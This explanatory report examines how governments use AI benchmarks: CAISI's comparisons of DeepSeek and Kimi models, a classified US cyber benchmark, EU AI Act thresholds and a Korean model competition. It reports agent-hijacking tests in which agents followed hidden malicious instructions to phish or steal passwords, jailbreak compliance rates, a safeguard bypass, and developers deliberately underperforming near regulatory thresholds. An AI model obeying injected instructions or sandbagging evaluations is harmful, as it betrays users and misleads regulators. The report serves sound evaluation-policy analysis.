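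### DeepSeek against American models

CAISI published its first big comparison in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every test, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

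In December 2025, CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and listed its scores next to the earlier ones. These are six of the eight benchmarks, with scores in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
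| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The size of the American lead depends on the test and on the American model. GPT-5 leads DeepSeek V3.1 by more than 30 points on Cybench but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro. Against gpt-oss, the only American model in the table that anyone can download, V3.1 is ahead on six of the eight benchmarks and behind on the two hacking tests.

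Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the September results that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI described the results as preliminary and said that including a model was not an endorsement, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

Lutnick's second claim has to rest on CAISI's security tests, because a lower score on a coding test doesn't make a model dangerous. In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation. In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common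 jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, and the American models complied with 8%.

Those results are relevant to a company that wants to build an agent on DeepSeek, but NIST's summary gives only the ratio for the hijacking test. A difference between 1% and 12% would matter much less than one between 8% and 96%.

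The claim about cost had the weakest support. NIST's summary has the heading "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the evidence under it covers only one U.S. model, which cost 35% less on average for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

### Private tests and missing comparisons

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored models, attacks the report as industrial policy presented as science. He complains that nobody can verify results from private benchmarks, and that CAISI compared DeepSeek with heavily safety-tuned commercial models instead of open ones such as Llama and Mistral. He also objects that the report conflates using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with downloading the model and running it locally, which does not.

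Hartford's complaint about open models is partly wrong, because CAISI did test gpt-oss. But the headline comparisons were with "frontier" or "reference" models, so they don't show whether weak safeguards are specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. Hartford calls gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak. He also spends much of the essay denying that DeepSeek's files contain spyware, a claim NIST's summary doesn't make.

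His objection to private benchmarks is harder to settle, since private items are also the best protection against contamination. Outsiders can at least compare CAISI's scores on public tests with those reported by other organizations. On GPQA, CAISI's GPT-5 score is within three points of OpenAI's and Epoch AI's. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI reported 63.0% for the same model, 12 points below OpenAI's score. CAISI has since acknowledged that its scores on that test tend to be low, probably because of its prompt, harness and token limit.

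GPT-5 leads Kimi K2 Thinking by 6.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's table, but Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone could move either model's score by more than that. The harness is much less likely to explain the 33-point gap on Cybench.

### Eight months behind, or three to seven

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but in CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5.

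CAISI combined its benchmarks using a statistical model similar to the one NIST recommends for generalized accuracy, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. It then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

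The method gives each of five subjects the same weight, and splits a subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. The weights below follow from that rule for the nine benchmarks V4 Pro took:

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 20% | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (puzzles) | 20% | 79 | 46 | 33 |
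| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 10% | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10% | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| FrontierScience | 10% | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10% | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 99 | 96 | 3 |

The weighted average gap is 20 points, and the top three rows account for almost 18 of them. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) attributes the large difference to the same three benchmarks and questions each one. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. On Epoch AI's index, which uses a similar statistical method on a different mix of tests, the gap between open and closed models has been three to seven months since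 early 2025.

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing any results, which is good evidence against the suspicion that it chose tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. It also matched DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. DeepSeek shouldn't have been able to train on the items in two of the three contested benchmarks, and a model that does well on public tests but worse on hidden ones may have overfit to the public ones.

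The harness is the other possible explanation. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent and capped its tokens. Brand and Lambert object that developers train models to work in richer harnesses such as Claude Code. They point out that tests like these make translating whole programs look impossible, although someone had just moved Bun, a large software project, to another language by changing a million lines. The harness affects American models too, so this objection doesn't show that the measured gap is too wide. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

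The finding on cost also reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI considered comparable. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but only a fifth as much for text the model has already processed, so which model is cheaper depends on the task.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that cost and "near-frontier performance" were among the reasons American businesses were adopting Chinese models. It also warned that these models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Lutnick's description of a rival far behind on both price and performance no longer held, little more than a year after he gave it.

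### Kimi K3 and a simulated break-in

CAISI's most detailed public cyber results come from a joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tasks.

ExploitBench asks a model to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, into a working attack. The model passes milestones along the way, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

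The percentages evidently include credit for early milestones, so they don't measure how often a model builds a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but didn't reach the last milestone, full control, on any of the 41 flaws. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20. With only 41 tasks, Kimi K3's zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The other task, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A model starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best models in earlier tests. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average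 number of steps is more informative.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A government can therefore use the comparison to judge how capable the models are, but not how much help an ordinary customer could get from them.

### From Claude Mythos to an executive order

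In 2026, Washington worried more about models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos than about Chinese models. In April, Anthropic described Mythos, then new, as able to find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and restricted access to it. The British and American tests support the broader claim that leading models have this kind of ability. By July, four publicly released closed models had each completed the 32-step attack at least once.

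Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention any specific model or test result. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things.

The order requires agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, and the agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't specify a numerical threshold, any test tasks or the capabilities a model must have to be covered.

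The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development would count as covered. If it would, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets. The company and the government can also work together to choose "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, to get the model early and strengthen their defenses.

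The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to those partners. The public release could come after that date, although the 30 days are often described as a review before release.

The section's final clause bars reading it as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company can refuse to take part without violating the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this approach could leave gaps if major developers stay out or the agencies define covered models too narrowly.

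Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let NIST test major models before release, also without any promise of public results. The order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter, based only on their cyber ability. It gave NIST's director a consulting role and didn't mention CAISI.

A week later, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's public findings had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to keep allowing publication "to the extent possible". CAISI still published its Kimi K3 assessment four weeks after his letter. That assessment gives the best American results without naming the models, whereas the May report on DeepSeek had named every one.

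### Decisions that didn't depend on a score

The government's two strongest interventions that summer came before the benchmark was finished. On June 12, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were unavailable for 19 days. It reportedly acted because of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, not because of a benchmark score.

A new jailbreak changes how many people can use a model's ability to write an attack, but not the ability itself, which is what a capability score measures. High cyber scores probably explain why officials took this jailbreak so seriously, but not why the order came on June 12, since the models could do the same things the day before.

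OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also had a restricted start. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week period in which only approved organizations could use it. De Mooy says about 100 organizations now have such access and that nobody has published how the government chooses them. In her account, the process depended on government pressure and on companies' calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Nobody has published a score or threshold that explains why the restriction lasted two weeks.

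Scores have had a clearer role in the companies' own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. This definition is public, unlike the NSA's. But it contains no percentage, so OpenAI has to judge whether its own model's test results cover "many" systems and whether those systems were "well-defended".

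### The argument over secrecy

The NSA has good reasons to keep its test items secret. A cyber benchmark can be scored without a panel of graders or a disputed answer key, because an attack either gives control of the target computer or it doesn't. But the benchmark needs fresh problems, and publishing them would invite contamination. Realistic items might also describe flaws that real systems still have.

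De Mooy accepts that reasoning for the test items but not for the threshold. She points out that the government has for decades published the technical limits that trigger export restrictions on encryption and computer hardware, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. She wants it to publish the kinds of ability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence, and a time limit after which the developer may release the model. She also wants developers to receive a written explanation and be able to appeal, and the government to report each year how many models it reviewed.

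The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on who checks the benchmark. The NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies, so they could check the benchmark without making it public.

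This side of the argument seems stronger, because automatically checking whether an attack worked removes only one source of error. SWE-bench Verified was also graded automatically, yet many of its tests were faulty. Wrong answers in FrontierMath went unnoticed partly because the benchmark was secret. Cleared reviewers could look for impossible tasks and unintended shortcuts with little risk to secrecy.

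On August 3, the White House said its voluntary AI testing framework was finished but didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also wouldn't say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Some companies had seen it, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from both left and right wants the document published. Secrecy also affects competition if a few large companies know the rules and their smaller competitors don't.

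In late August, the NSA's deputy director said publicly that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but didn't say which companies were taking part in the program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House's framework for testing models was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

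A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus found revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Around the start of November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House cyber office withheld all 30 of its records, citing national security (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*).

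As of December 2026, the order is still the main public source on the benchmark. The public doesn't know the tasks, the harness, the threshold or which models are above it.

### How a setup could move a model across the threshold

Nobody outside the process can rerun the classified test, so its reproducibility depends on choices that only the testers can see. Earlier cyber results show that such choices could matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5% on a newer version of ExploitBench under looser limits. If the threshold were 10%, whether the model was covered would depend on those limits.

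Reasoning effort could do the same, since it made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. Like hacking, the benchmark's puzzle games require a long series of steps in which a model has to remember what it has tried.

A threshold also reverses the incentive developers have at a product launch, which is to use the setup that gives the highest score. A developer that wants to avoid a government review would prefer a plain harness, a tight token limit and safeguards that block half the tasks. Testers can keep such a setup from lowering the score by running each model at its highest effort, in the best harness they can build, with safeguards off. UK AISI and CAISI switched off safeguards for the American models in July, but there is no public information on whether the NSA does so.

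The results of even a careful test can go out of date without any change to the model. A model that scored below a cyber threshold in its 30-day review could exceed it a few months later if someone finds a better setup, as OpenAI did for Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

Chance can also put models near the threshold on the wrong side of it. Suppose the test has 41 tasks, as ExploitBench does, each model attempts each task once, and the threshold is half the tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45% would solve 21 or more about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 55% would fall short about as often. The NSA could reduce these errors by using more tasks and treating scores near the threshold as uncertain.

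### Whether the score predicts harm

The order defines the construct as "advanced cyber capabilities", which a test of working attacks measures fairly directly. But the reason for the review is potential harm, which depends on much more than a model's capabilities.

The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked lacked the people and software that watch for intruders on real networks. The model faced no consequences for actions that would be easy to detect, and the designers had built in a route to the final goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. A score on this kind of test is weak evidence of how the model would perform in an attack on a bank.

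Harm also depends on who can use the ability. In an invented example, Model A completes 70% of attacks with safeguards off, and Model B completes 20%. Model A's safeguards block 95% of malicious requests, and Model B has none. A criminal who makes one request therefore gets a successful attack 3.5% of the time from Model A and 20% of the time from Model B. A capability threshold of 50% would cover only Model A. If someone then finds a reliable jailbreak, Model A immediately becomes the more dangerous of the two, which may be roughly what officials feared in June.

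Model B resembles an open-weight model like Kimi K3, which any user can modify and whose safeguards had no effect in the July test. A voluntary American framework is unlikely to delay a Chinese developer's release. So the models that go through the review may be the ones their developers already restrict most.

The same skill is useful for defense, so the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A high score could therefore be a reason to give some organizations a model sooner.

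The government could check its scores against results from the clearinghouse that the order also creates, a Treasury-led effort in which agencies and companies find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. If models with higher classified scores also find more confirmed flaws in real software, that would be evidence that the benchmark measures a practical skill. To link the scores to harm, investigators would also need to record which models attackers used in real incidents. Without published scores or designations, only people inside the process could make either comparison.

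## Benchmark scores in the EU AI Act and in South Korea's model competition

The NSA keeps its benchmark and its threshold secret. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks but doesn't name any or set a score. In 2026, a private firm's benchmark index counted for a quarter of the marks in the South Korean government's competition to choose national AI models.

### How a model comes under the EU's stricter rules

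The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators must evaluate with appropriate methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

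The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The bar therefore rises as the best models improve, and someone has to decide which models count as the most advanced. Article 51 provides a simpler test by presuming that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can estimate that number before anyone has run a benchmark. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks without a new law.

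Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The list includes the model's size, its training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, and how many businesses and people use it. The Act doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 52 lets the developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, though the Commission can reject the argument. The developer can ask for a reassessment at least six months after a designation, if it has new reasons.

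Under Article 55, the developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties cost money, so a developer whose model is near the systemic-risk threshold could benefit from a low benchmark score.

### One score from four benchmarks

In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre released six outside studies on how to apply these rules, which don't represent the Commission's position. One of them, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren's *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describes a way to turn benchmark scores into a yes-or-no answer.

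The worked example covers 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 (the hardest level), and HumanEval. It combines the scores by principal component analysis, which summarizes several scores in one number. The method rescales the benchmarks to have the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that spreads the models out the most. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the sum serves as a measure of general ability. With each score written as a fraction of 1, the formula multiplies the GPQA Diamond score by 3.27, the MMLU-Pro score by 2.60, the MATH level 5 score by 2.30 and the HumanEval score by 1.98, then adds the four results and subtracts 5.25.

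The threshold is GPT-4o's result, 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o only as an illustration, and say that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025.

The combined score captures 69% of the variation among the models. The rest includes unusual strengths, so the formula could underrate a model that is exceptional at programming but average at everything else. After rescaling, the four tests have almost equal weights, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a plain average as a simpler alternative that would probably lose very little.

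### How a few points can move a model across the line

Mistral Large scored 0.94 and missed the threshold by 0.05. Three or four more correct answers out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, or about 1.6 percentage points, would have closed the gap. Even with the three runs the study recommends for this test, the standard error from randomness in the model's answers could be as high as two percentage points.

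Differences in setup can matter more than chance, because they often push several scores in the same direction. In this invented example, two testers run the same model, and Tester B's more forgiving answer extraction adds three points to every score:

| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 70% | 73% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42% | 45% |
| MATH level 5 | 48% | 51% |
| HumanEval | 88% | 91% |
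| Combined score | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| Above the threshold of 0.99? | No | Yes |

Four real models in the study scored within 0.30 of GPT-4o, so a shift of this size could have reclassified any of them.

Hobbhahn and colleagues call the method "clearly sufficiently robust". When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points to every score, the ranking barely changed (Kendall's tau of 0.97). But that figure covers all 33 models, most of which have scores that are far apart, and a regulator needs to know whether a particular model is above or below the threshold. If the threshold stayed fixed, errors of that size would put Mistral Large above it about a third of the time.

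The study also discloses a much larger error. DeepSeek R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI had measured 71.7%, because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. It finished 31st of 33, although DeepSeek V3, the model it was built on, scored 1.83, well above the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous. But the settings they suggest for an official test cover the prompt, temperature and number of runs, not the token limit or reasoning effort, so another tester could make the same mistake.

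To save money, the study proposes letting a model skip the other tests if it scores below a cutoff on MMLU-Pro, such as 65%. R1 scored 49.9% because of a faulty setup, which would have exempted it from the other tests.

### When every strong model scores above 90%

The formula also works less well once strong models approach the maximum on all four tests. Suppose a leading model scores 91%, 95%, 99% and 98%, and a cheaper one scores 89%, 90%, 98% and 97%. Their combined scores are 4.44 and 4.18, a smaller gap than the one between Testers A and B, who tested the same model.

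The two models could still differ greatly on harder work. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was six points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond but 39 points behind on hacking tasks.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the top three models are within one point of its maximum, and would review the tests and the threshold every six months. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, however, perfect models may stay at 96%, and the benchmark would never meet the condition for being dropped. Under their proposal, the regulator could therefore lower the maximum, but it would have to know how many answers are wrong.

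The full proposal adds two tests with longer tasks: a 50-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified and part of MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering. These could distinguish better between strong models, but their scores depend more on the harness. A single run on 50 problems also has a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

### Testing for danger as well as ability

A combined score, whether high or low, doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), recommends considering harmful behavior alongside general ability.

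Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing to keep costs down. Every general-purpose model would take cheap tests of general ability, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that pass an ability threshold, or that are meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would take expensive tests of specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

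Vanschoren warns that a model with modest general scores could still help someone build a weapon, but the plan's first tier doesn't check for weapons knowledge. Such a model could therefore avoid the second tier unless its developer intended it for a sensitive use or it failed one of the quick checks.

Vanschoren considers the available safety tests quite mature for cybersecurity but at an early stage for manipulation and loss of control. Many safety benchmarks cover only a narrow problem, and many use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable.

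### The Korean team that led the index and lost

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT is running a multi-round competition to develop national foundation models, and the government supplies the teams with chips. The ministry dropped two of the original five teams in January 2026 and then admitted another, the start-up Motif Technologies. It plans to choose two winners in early 2027.

The second round, in August, was scored out of 100. Benchmarks were worth 40 marks, of which 25 depended on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the composite index on which GPT-6 Astra later tied with its predecessor. The other 15 came from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean government agency. A panel of ten experts could award up to 35 marks, and users up to 25.

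Motif's model had the highest index score of the four teams, 47. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Motif still finished last and went out. It accepted the result at first, then filed an objection nine days later. The ministry published detailed scores that evening, and Lee Seung-hyun (2026), in the Korean column *Is Motif's objection justified?*, reports them. LG's marks for benchmarks and users follow from its total and the published gaps between teams:

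| | Maximum | Motif | LG AI Research | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 22.5 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.5 | 28.8 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 68.8 |

Motif lost the most ground in the user evaluation. The users included 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, according to the Korean report *Detailed second-round results released* (Seo, 2026). Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing. If they had, LG and SK Telecom, which are household names, could have had an advantage over Motif, which had about 30 developers.

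Motif also complained that the ministry's formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four marks. Lee Seung-hyun defends this as a sensible correction, because nobody knows exactly what a gap on the index means. But the published numbers are consistent with the ministry simply dividing every index score by four. On that formula, a team would have needed 100 on the index to earn all 25 marks, and even the best models in the world scored only in the 60s.

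That choice affected which team was eliminated. If the ministry had given the top team all 25 marks for the index and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with about 79 marks and LG with about 78, so LG would have been last. If the ministry had also rescaled the other parts of the evaluation this way, Motif would again have been last, by about half a mark.

The results can also differ because the parts measured different things. The index tests only English text, according to Lee Seung-hyun, whereas the ministry wanted models that Korean industry and universities could use. The NIA's tests included Korean, and Motif came last on those too, though only 0.7 marks behind the leader.

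### Did Motif train for the test?

AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, had announced on LinkedIn that it was the "sole data partner" for Motif's model. It advertised the model's results on several benchmarks, two of which were then part of the index. According to the Korean report *Motif's chief denies "benchmaxxing"* (Seo, 2026), AfterQuery's business is to find a model's weak areas on benchmarks and supply data to improve them.

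Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, replied that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent tasks and that a generally useful model needs such data. According to Lim, the score rose because the model had become a better agent.

Both descriptions could be true. Practice on banking tasks could teach a model to use tools carefully, or teach it habits that help only on one banking test. The ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting. But Seo's Korean report *Ministry considers changes to third evaluation* (2026) quotes critics who object that the firm sees only a model's outputs, which can't reveal its training data.

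Artificial Analysis said it checks models' answers, reasoning and score patterns for signs of such training. It didn't say whether it had found any such signs or what it would do if it did, according to the Korean report *Artificial Analysis responds to "benchmaxxing" dispute* (Kim, 2026).

Motif's poor ratings from users are consistent with the accusation, but a capable model could also get them if it had an unpolished interface or little training in Korean. Testing the model before and after it trained on AfterQuery's data, using tasks unlike those in the index, would provide better evidence. Motif's preview version scored 44 in July, so the final version gained only about three points. Without that gain, Motif would still have led the index by seven points. But the preview may have been trained on the same data, so these scores don't settle whether the accusation is true.

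### Plans for the third round

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government needed to ask whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still worked. Officials plan to use a "moving target", discussing the criteria with the remaining teams and adjusting them as AI changes. This would make it harder for teams to train their models for the test, but it would also give officials more discretion, which could lead to new complaints about fairness.

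Some of the remaining teams want benchmarks to count for less. They have an interest in that, since all three scored well below Motif on the index. Experts quoted in Seo's Korean report *How should the third evaluation work?* (2026) suggest using a wider range of benchmarks and replacing impressions of usability with measurements that others can repeat. One of them, Park Seung-hee, wants the ministry to record the exact model version, interface and tools that users tried, which would help distinguish a weak model from a good model in a poor app.

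Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 40% on September 4. Its co-founder George Cameron said in a Korean interview that this had nothing to do with Motif (Jang, 2026). The same update lifted GPT-6 Astra to second place, a day after the old version had ranked it below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. If a country used the index in two rounds of a competition, an update between rounds could therefore change its teams' ranking even if their models stayed the same.

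### Who gains from a low score

In the Korean competition, each index point was worth a quarter of a mark, regardless of a team's standing. To overtake LG on the index alone, Motif would have needed about 13 more index points, which would have put it roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

When a regulation sets a threshold score, a developer gains only by scoring below it. To do so in the Joint Research Centre example, OpenAI's o3-mini would have had to lose about 21 points on every test, which customers would notice, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B would have had to lose little more than one point on each.

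Hobbhahn and colleagues expect developers to avoid deliberate underperformance for fear of looking weak. That should work for o3-mini, but a one-point drop would hardly damage a developer's reputation, and developers of models close to the threshold have the most to gain from underperforming. The study also proposes banning training on the test items, whether to raise or lower a score. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the developer's stated method, the regulator's score would count. This last rule wouldn't catch a developer whose stated method was poor, for example because it set a tight token limit.

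The Act's computation threshold is harder to manipulate in this way, because the choice of prompt or harness doesn't affect how much computation went into training. But a developer above the threshold can still argue that its model is an exception, and weak benchmark results could help its case.

A competition needs secret test items and equal numbers of attempts to stop teams from inflating their scores, whereas a regulator has to catch scores that are too low. The regulator could start by comparing submitted scores with the developer's advertising. A company that submits 42% to the regulator and announces 50% to customers has to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, so the regulator would need the full test setup behind both scores.
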